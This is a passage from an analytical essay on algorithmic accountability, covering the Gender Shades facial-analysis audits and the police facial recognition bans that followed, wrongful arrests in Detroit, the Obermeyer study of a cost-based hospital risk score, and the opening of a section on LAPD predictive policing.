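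Elsewhere, courts have kept using the scores despite the dispute over them. Soon after Congress ordered a new risk tool for federal prisons in December 2018, The Appeal reported that nearly every state and the federal system had adopted risk assessment in some form, counting sentencing and parole as well as bail. There is no official count of the courts that use pretrial scores in 2026, and counties adopt and drop them individually. But federal courts and many large counties still use them routinely, and the research in which judges described citing them to justify punishment appeared five years after the Pretrial Justice Institute stopped supporting them.

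## The Gender Shades audit and limits on facial recognition in the United States

American courts kept using risk scores despite years of criticism, but facial recognition met more resistance. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using it, and more than a dozen other cities followed by the end of 2020. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police forces. Reformers often credit a 2018 audit called Gender Shades for these limits, so this case is a good test of their claim that audits supply the evidence for bans.

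The audit tested software that classifies faces, but the argument about policing was over software that identifies people. Classification, or facial analysis, estimates a trait such as age or gender from a single photograph without identifying the person. Facial recognition compares photographs to estimate whether they show the same person. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison when it checks a user's face against its owner's. Police mostly use one-to-many searches, in which an officer uploads an image, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software looks for similar faces among thousands or millions of mugshots and driving-licence photographs.

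Recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, measures how similar two lists are and returns the candidates that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to miss the right person but produces more false matches. Larger databases also make false matches more likely. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a search of 50 million photographs will return about 50 people who merely look like the suspect.

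### How the audit worked

Joy Buolamwini began the project as a master's student at the MIT Media Lab, after face-detection software failed to find her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft, whose software they tested. Most of the photographs researchers then used to test such software showed light-skinned people. In one benchmark from the American standards agency NIST, only 4.4 per cent of the people were dark-skinned women, so a product could fail on them and still score well.

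For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and because skin colour differs sharply between the African and European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They labelled everyone male or female from names, titles and appearance, because the products they were testing recognised only those two categories.

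In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product assigned to the wrong gender.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
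| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the test set but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each product's errors. A company looking only at the last column might still have thought its product was ready to sell.

Differences in image quality could have explained the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because their quality was consistent and the parliamentarians' skin types varied widely. In that group, Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 24 per cent of darker-skinned women.

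### What the companies fixed

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

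| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate also fell at the three companies from the first audit, by 6 to 8 percentage points. The proofs about bail scores had ruled out this kind of improvement for predictions of crime, because no one can predict crime perfectly. A gender classifier can label almost everyone correctly, at least as its makers define the task, so a company can shrink the gap between groups without treating anyone worse.

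Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so the re-audit cannot show that the named companies improved faster than the others. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced them. The error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM repeated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the re-audit's figure, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

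Amazon, which was selling its product Rekognition to police, disputed the findings. In a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the re-audit misleading. He objected that a test of gender classification could not measure facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. He also wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not said what confidence threshold they applied, although Amazon told police to use 99 per cent. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in gender classification between six ethnic groups. When Amazon searched for members of parliament among a million other faces, it got no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. ITIF, a Washington think tank, agreed in its *Note to Press* (2019)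 that journalists had confused two technologies "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

Amazon was right about the distinction, but its argument depended on police using the product as it recommended. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the few publicly known police customers, said it did not use the recommended threshold. Buolamwini added that customers often keep older versions, that software can give wrong results with high confidence, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, defended its searches of about 350,000 mugshots by saying that a person made the final decision, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers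 Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

In December 2019 NIST published a test of 189 facial recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. Gender Shades had not measured facial recognition, but it had correctly raised the possibility that recognition would have the same kind of problem. Amazon was not among the companies tested. Wood had written that Rekognition was too large to download and test elsewhere.

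### Objections to a more accurate product

Six months before Gender Shades came out, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against fixing the problem it described. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) responded to Buolamwini's talks about the white mask. He sympathised with her, but he wanted to abolish police and prisons, and asked who would gain from software that could reliably identify black people. More than 100 million American adults were already in police face databases, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people in the unrest that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a black man fatally injured in police custody. Hassein thought black people might gain a temporary advantage from being hard for the software to identify. He suggested that they demand a ban on police use, and that programmers work on ways to fool the cameras.

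Hassein's suggestion that inaccuracy offers some protection holds only when the software misses someone. A false match leads police to the wrong person, and NIST found that false matches were the errors that fell most heavily on black and Asian people. Inaccuracy would not have protected the people whom police later arrested by mistake. The ban Hassein demanded would address both types of error.

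Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, went further and objected to the technology even if it worked perfectly for every face. Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued that assigning numbers to faces in order to compare and sort them repeats the methods of racial science, and so will push any society towards racism. He also argued that the risks outweigh the benefits for most uses. Plutonium is worth the danger for a few purposes, such as powering space probes, but not for heating houses, which safer fuels can do. Facial recognition likewise has a few good uses, such as helping blind people, which a regulator could license, and Stark wanted governments to ban almost all the rest.

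Stark's first argument is hard to test and seems too broad. A phone can recognize its owner without putting anyone in a racial category, though the same methods can be used to classify people by race. His comparison of harms and benefits is easier to apply, because it depends on whether a less dangerous method would work as well in each setting. It does not settle the hardest cases, such as the search for a missing child, which The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "Plutonium of AI"* (2019) gave as an example of why some people wanted regulation rather than a ban.

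The companies had said that better data would fix the gap, but collecting that data caused new problems. In 2019 IBM released descriptions of a million face photographs, which it had taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr and chosen to be more varied than those in the usual sets. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that many of the photographers, who had allowed others to reuse their pictures, had never imagined this use, and that the people in the pictures had not given consent. IBM answered that the project was for research and would make the technology more accurate. According to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, a photographer later led a class action against the company.

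Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) recounts a newspaper investigation in which Google's contractors said they had offered people on the street $5 gift cards for face scans. They said they had daily quotas and orders to favour people with dark skin, and that managers encouraged them to approach homeless people and to describe the scan as a "selfie game". City officials in Atlanta demanded an explanation. In an email quoted in The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, Google executives said the company wanted a phone feature that worked for every skin tone. According to one contractor, no Google manager was present when the order to seek out black homeless people was given.

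An essay published by the AI Now Institute called the scans "predatory inclusion", historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that include marginalised people on terms that harm them. Frank Pasquale had used the same phrase in his LPE Project essay to predict how opponents of facial recognition would see attempts to add more minority faces to its databases. The complaint about Google's scans differs from Hassein's, however. Google could have paid people properly and told them what they were agreeing to, and a phone that unlocks for dark-skinned owners is useful to them. Hassein objected to what police would do with a system that worked, and consent would not have addressed that objection.

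### The auditors' own doubts

Buolamwini, Gebru and Deborah Raji, who led the re-audit, soon published a warning about audits like theirs. Gebru was by then at Google, which she left in December 2020 in a dispute over a different paper. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran a new audit, partly to show how audits can go wrong. In October 2019, they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups.

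In gender classification, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. For Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, it was 19.1 points. In estimating age to within eight years, the gap was 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. Both companies seemed to have fixed the task that auditors had embarrassed them over, but not age estimation. The exact figures deserve some caution because celebrity photographs are an easy test and the groups differed in age.

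The audit also burdened the people it was meant to protect. The source database held far fewer pictures of black celebrities than of white ones, so balancing the groups made a black person's photograph about twice as likely to end up in the test set. None of the celebrities had agreed to be included. Companies could also respond to an audit by restricting access to their products. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall. Both became harder for outsiders to test, even if business customers kept using them. Auditing gender classification also risked making the practice seem reasonable, although even an accurate classifier leaves out people who are neither male nor female.

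Several bills then before legislators would have made good audit results a condition for using facial recognition. Raji and colleagues opposed this, writing that an audit can justify stopping a product but cannot justify its use. They described their own benchmark as "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". Their claim is narrower than the usual defence of audits, and a legislature can easily ignore it.

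### From the audits to the bans

In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini presented her audit's error rates to a committee of Congress and called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until the country had suitable rules. She testified eight days after San Francisco's vote and cited the city's ban as a sign of public concern, so by then the auditors and the campaigners for bans were on the same side.

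It is harder to say how much the audits contributed to the city bans. San Francisco's ordinance rests mostly on civil liberties. It cites the threat of constant government monitoring and the danger of worsening racial injustice, which a more accurate product would not remove. Oakland passed its ban two months later, and its council president listed biased data and inaccuracy among her reasons, along with intrusiveness and the risk of abuse. In Boston, police commissioner William Gross told the council in June 2020 that he was not interested in the technology until it was 100 per cent accurate, and mentioned that, as a black man, he could be misidentified himself. The city banned it that month. Objections about accuracy make a ban easier to pass, but they also give the police a reason to ask for the technology again when it improves.

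George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020 explains the companies' decisions much better than it explains the earliest bans, since half a dozen cities had acted before it. Amazon had already resisted pressure from the re-audit, from a civil liberties group's test that matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and from protests by its own employees and shareholders. In the two weeks after the murder, no new findings about error rates came out, but there were demonstrations across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general facial recognition business, Amazon paused police use for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law.

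The audits had still made it easier for the companies to stop selling facial recognition to police. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that the company had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped, because software trained mostly on white men would lead officers to hold too many women and minorities for questioning. That refusal came a year before the protests and was based on the kind of error the audits had measured. By the time of the protests, researchers had also discredited the companies' product, and giving it up cost them little. IBM had withdrawn its public version the previous autumn, and most police forces bought from specialists that did not stop selling, such as NEC, Idemia and, increasingly, Clearview AI.

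Washington State offers some evidence for displacement. Its legislature had considered a moratorium, which the American Civil Liberties Union supported. In March 2020 it instead passed a law, sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft, that let agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions. One condition required suppliers to open their products to independent tests for accuracy and bias. In this case, an audit requirement took the place of a moratorium, with a company's backing. The campaign continued, however, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology.

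### The arrests in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurred still from the shop's camera through facial recognition, and one possible match was an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Detectives showed a line-up that included the photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

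The line-up was not the independent check it was supposed to be. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video, so a witness comparing the line-up with the same video was likely to choose the person the software had found. A more accurate algorithm does not solve this. If the thief is not in the database, even the best possible search returns the person who looks most like him, and the closer the resemblance, the more likely a witness is to choose that person.

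Williams's case was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to become public, and others from Detroit came to light later. Police there had arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, and in 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. All three were black. Of the 70 facial recognition searches Detroit police made in 2020 up to 22 June, 68 used a photograph of a black person. With nearly all searches aimed at black people, nearly all of the software's mistakes would affect black residents even if its error rate were the same for every race.

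In June 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, without other evidence linking the person to the crime. They must also train officers in the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and review cases since 2017 in which they used it to get a warrant. The settlement let police keep the system but changed how they act on its results, the step that had failed and that none of the audits had tested. Similar arrests have continued elsewhere. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, no relation to Robert, even though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

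### What has lasted

San Francisco, Boston and Portland, Oregon, have kept their bans, and by the end of 2024 fifteen states limited police use of facial recognition, for example by requiring a warrant or allowing searches only for serious crimes. But The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and loosened it in 2022. In 2025 the Post revealed that the city's police had been receiving alerts for two years from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

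In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature gave specific permission. Concerns about accuracy had been one argument for the ban. A year later the state replaced it with a law allowing police to use products that had scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues had warned against this, and it is the clearest American example of an accuracy test legitimising the technology, as critics feared. However, Virginia's police had also lobbied for the change by pointing to unsolved crimes, and might have won it without the test.

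The companies' record is also mixed. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Congress has not passed the law Microsoft said it was waiting for. In 2022, four years after improving the gender classifier that Gender Shades had tested, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature.

Recognition software has improved greatly since the audits. NIST now tests it continuously and publishes each algorithm's errors by sex, age and region of birth. With good photographs, the leading products miss very few people in any group. False match rates still vary much more between groups. They are usually highest for older women born in West Africa or parts of Asia and lowest for men born in Eastern Europe, and the highest rate is often dozens of times the lowest. British tests of police software have found similar gaps. An agency can reduce false matches for everyone by raising the threshold,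 but this causes more misses, and the images that police and immigration officers work with are often worse than NIST's.

Local bans do not bind federal agents, who have greatly expanded their use of the technology. By the summer of 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that the app relied on a system built for border checks. A year later, Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported a plan to give a similar app to local police. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) reported that the plan covered more than 1,200 departments in 32 states, which would search a federal database with 250 million entries.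 Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local forces already had access by June.

The agency is also building an organisation around these searches. In *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*, Kimery (2026) described a planned network of analysts, costing more than $100 million, to link field offices with the national centres that handle identity queries. In October, Kimery reported in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026) that the agency was connecting its enforcement databases and was already using 12 AI applications.

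Mobile Fortify uses software from NEC, one of the most accurate suppliers in NIST's tests. But in court testimony reported in January 2026, an immigration official said the app had given two different wrong names for the same woman. The consequences of such errors depend on how much weight officers give a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE regarded a match as "definitive" and that its officers could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. Better software would reduce the number of citizens detained through false matches. It would also help ICE find more of the people it wants to deport, and whether that is an improvement depends on one's view of the deportations.

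## A hospital risk score that used cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate treatment and primary care doctors keep extra appointments free, to catch problems such as worsening diabetes before they become emergencies. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets one. Few critics object to the programmes themselves. A high score gets a patient help, unlike a high bail score, which can keep a defendant in jail. In 2019 researchers found that one widely used score underrated the needs of black patients. They also found the cause and a way to correct most of the error, which makes this the best example reformers have.

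The score came from Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), hospitals had started using such tools to cope with new insurance contracts that made them share the financial risk of their patients' care. By industry estimates, software of this type assesses about 200 million people in the United States each year.

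Developers of these tools assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from a place, so they try to predict need. But medical databases don't record future need, so Impact Pro instead predicted what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, and it did not use race. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of what its users care about. It seemed a sensible choice because sick people usually cost more to treat and insurers have exact figures.

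Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates, and the software forecasts everyone's costs perfectly.

| | Chronic conditions | Cost last year | Predicted cost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Patient B | 4 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Patient C | 3 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

A and B have the same four illnesses. A sees specialists regularly, while B lives far from the clinic, loses pay for every hour off work and skips appointments. Ranking by illness would give the places to A and B, but ranking by cost gives them to A and C, so B misses out on extra care because B has already had too little. The software's cost forecasts are already perfect, so better data or a better algorithm would not help B as long as the software predicts cost. If black patients are in B's position more often than white patients, the score will put them at a disadvantage even if the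 software has no information about race.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that this was happening at a large academic hospital. They audited the software as a third party and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. But they had access to far more information than most outside auditors, including the software's input data and scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

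The researchers followed a main sample of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider them if they scored above the 55th.

To compare the health of patients with the same score, the researchers counted each patient's chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

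However, the score predicted costs almost exactly for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Impact Pro was therefore fair by the standard Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, that a score should mean the same thing for both races. It would also have passed a simple comparison of selection rates. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and nearly 18 per cent of those above the automatic cutoff, so an auditor might have concluded that the score favoured them. The score selected them more often because they were sicker, but it still selected far too few of them given how sick they were.

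The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they had more emergency visits and more dialysis, which patients need once their kidneys fail. The researchers pointed to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic even with insurance, and to how doctors treat black patients. In one trial, black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a black doctor.

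### What a new label changed

The study's best-known number comes from a simulation that replaced white patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure came from the swaps, not from software, and it measures how badly the score ranked people. A working replacement would achieve less. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known when a forecast is made, and they only ever replaced white patients with black ones. To see how much less a replacement would achieve, the researchers trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested each on patients left out of its training data.

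| Label the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group, and that group now had about 40 per cent more of the chronic conditions, but the model identified fewer of the expensive patients. This seems a good trade-off for a programme meant to help the sick, though a hospital that mainly wants to save money might disagree.

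The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then worked together to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the model's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

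The 46.5 per cent figure comes from the simulation, which estimated who would qualify at one hospital if someone could rank patients by their actual illnesses. The 84 per cent figure comes from the work with the manufacturer, which used a model that a company could sell and measured how much sicker black patients were than white patients with equal scores across the country. Neither figure measures how many patients received better care.

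Doctors' review had corrected only a little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2 per cent were black. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked the patients whom the new model predicted to be sickest within each band of scores. Changing the label would therefore have corrected much more of the error than doctors did. This is an advantage over bail, where judges' own choices offset most of the gains expected from a better ranking.

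### What the word "bias" leaves out

In the same issue, *Science* published *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton. She praised the study for tracing the harm to an ordinary-looking choice of label, but objected to the researchers' own wording. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". Obermeyer and colleagues had attributed part of the spending gap to something about black patients' interactions with the health care system, whereas Benjamin attributed it to racism in institutions and in the people who work there.

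She made the same complaint about the claim that black patients lack trust in medicine. The claim treats the problem as theirs, even though the medical industry has not been trustworthy. Her example was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study's usual name mentions only the place and leaves out the agency that ran it.

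The wording matters because, if the trouble is "bias" in an algorithm, a company can repair the algorithm and consider the matter closed. Retraining the algorithm on a new label would get patient B a nurse, but it would not explain why B had gone without specialists for years or make anyone pay for them. It also would not add places to the programme, so each patient who gets in because of the new ranking takes someone else's place, and a black patient just below the cutoff still gets nothing extra.

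The new label is also flawed, because it counts a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and European law, notes that poor access to care leads to underdiagnosis in medical records. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are, much as lower spending made them look healthier under the old label. The remaining gap is probably larger than 7,758 conditions.

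None of this justifies keeping the old label, and Benjamin did not suggest that it did. She wanted researchers to move on from scoring patients to measuring how hospitals and other institutions produce the risks that patients face. The audit's $1,801 gap in spending at the same level of illness is close to such a measure because it describes the health system. A regulator with the right records could calculate this gap for every hospital and insurer in the country.

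### Who decided to predict cost

In August 2026, Massimo Ragnedda and Maria Laura Ruiu's *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* used the hospital score as its lead example, describing the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They worry about audits that begin after an institution has chosen its objective. An auditor may certify that a system meets its target fairly, and the public may take this as approval of the target. They call this "bias laundering", and they don't think it requires bad intent from the auditor. It is a more specific form of the legitimation that other critics fear.

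Their remedy is a "power test" with four questions. Who defined the problem, and what stands in for the real goal? Who controls the data, the model and the contract? Who gets the benefits, and who suffers from the errors? Who can contest a decision and have it changed? They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews without creating a new agency. They also want affected people to have a say in a system's goals before it is deployed.

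Ragnedda and Ruiu overstate what relabelling achieved by crediting a closer measure of need with the whole rise to 46.5 per cent. They may also overstate what their first question would have achieved. Nobody had hidden the cost label. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. If asked to justify the proxy, any of these organisations could have correctly answered that sick people cost more to treat. Patients' medical records were needed to show that this answer was not good enough. A power test would have helped if it had obliged someone to check the proxy against those records.

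The question about benefits and errors is more useful when a system's purpose is to save money than when cost stands in for something else. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies that run it earn part of their pay from the savings on denials, so a better label would not remove their reason to refuse requests. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them.

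### Does the case count against the structural critique?

The correction changed what the software predicted. Most bias mitigation treats the label as correct and evens out a model's errors in predicting it across groups. That would have achieved almost nothing here, because the errors in predicting cost were already nearly even. Somebody had to ask whether the software was predicting the right thing. Critics such as Selbst and colleagues had been telling the field to look beyond the model in this way, and to that extent the case fits the structural critique.

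But the people who asked the question were technical researchers, and they used data to answer it. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had also worked on the New York bail simulation. The owner and the programme's stated purpose stayed the same, and the new label brought the software closer to that purpose. This counts heavily against the broad claim that work on an existing system leaves the main harm untouched. For a patient with four chronic conditions and no nurse, the ranking was a large part of the harm, and a better ranking would remove that part.

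This case also counts against the displacement claim. On 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to either show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. Two US senators later wrote to major insurers. The study led officials to press harder, even though a fix was already available.

UnitedHealth's reply gives the critics more support. The Star Tribune quoted the company as saying that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Hospitals used the score to find patients in need, but their contracts also rewarded them for holding down spending, and the corrected index still included cost. The fix worked because the hospitals' and patients' interests overlapped enough for a compromise.

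This case was unusually easy to fix because nearly everyone agreed on what the score should measure, and the hospital already had better data on it. Courts, by contrast, have records of arrests but not of all the crimes people commit, and in welfare investigations such as Amsterdam's the label itself is in dispute. Where no better label exists, researchers can try to correct the biased one statistically. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which also uses health costs as an example, warns that the usual methods depend on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the data, and that these may not hold in practice.

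### Adoption and the law

The manufacturer and the researchers hoped to put the correction into a future version of the product, but nobody has published a count of the hospitals that use a corrected score. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study, told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". But he thought the senators' letters to insurers had had a great impact.

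Obermeyer wanted Medicare and other public programmes to pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated plainly what it predicted and its predictions were accurate for each protected group in an independent dataset. Nobody would need to see the code. He also told the committee that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.

Outsiders have trouble even finding out which tools hospitals use. In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the heads of 30 hospitals for lists of their commercial software. He offered them confidentiality in return, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG seeks hospital cooperation in racial bias probe*.

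The main federal protection is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical algorithms. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, as the department confirmed in its *Notice of Vacatur* (2026).

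The rule requires "reasonable efforts". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a hospital should look into a tool if it has reason to believe that the tool uses a variable such as race, or otherwise should know that the tool could discriminate. The department declined to require any particular remedy. Impact Pro did not use race, so a hospital checking only for that variable would have missed the problem. Since 2019, though, hospitals have had difficulty arguing that they could not have known that scores based on cost could discriminate.

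HHS weakened other protections in 2026 by removing the parts of its Title VI regulations that dealt with unintended effects. Title VI is the older ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* lists, among the removed parts, a ban on criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, even unintentionally. A cost label is such a criterion. It is now less certain how far Section 1557 covers unintentional disparities.

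The federal government is also dropping a disclosure requirement. Since January 2025, developers of certified medical-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in the software, including its intended use, training data and performance. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office for health information technology, ends this requirement on 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information and that the burden discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the people who actually used the information were the hospital staff who buy and check software. Bonta had also objected in a letter, which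 his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026).

Disclosure alone would probably not have revealed Impact Pro's bias, since its makers openly said that it predicted cost. But the Section 1557 rule assumed that hospitals could use these disclosures when they assessed a tool. From 28 December, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a score discriminates, but they will have to negotiate for the information in their own contracts.

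## Predictive policing in Los Angeles

In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using two programmes to decide where officers should patrol and whom they should watch. PredPol, a commercial product, forecast where crime would happen. Operation LASER, which the department designed with a research firm, picked out both places and people. The department ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The programmes' most persistent opponent, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, had demanded that it end both. The coalition, a volunteer group based in the downtown district of Skid Row, wants to abolish the police, and it saw reform as a way to keep the programmes going.

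### Forecasting places and scoring people

PredPol divided the city into 500-by-500-foot squares and marked the riskiest ones on a map for each 12-hour shift. Officers were supposed to drive to a marked square when they had no calls to answer, so that would-be thieves would see them. The LAPD used the forecasts only for car theft and theft from cars.

The model behind the software comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimates the crime rate in a square at time t as:

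μ + Σ θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

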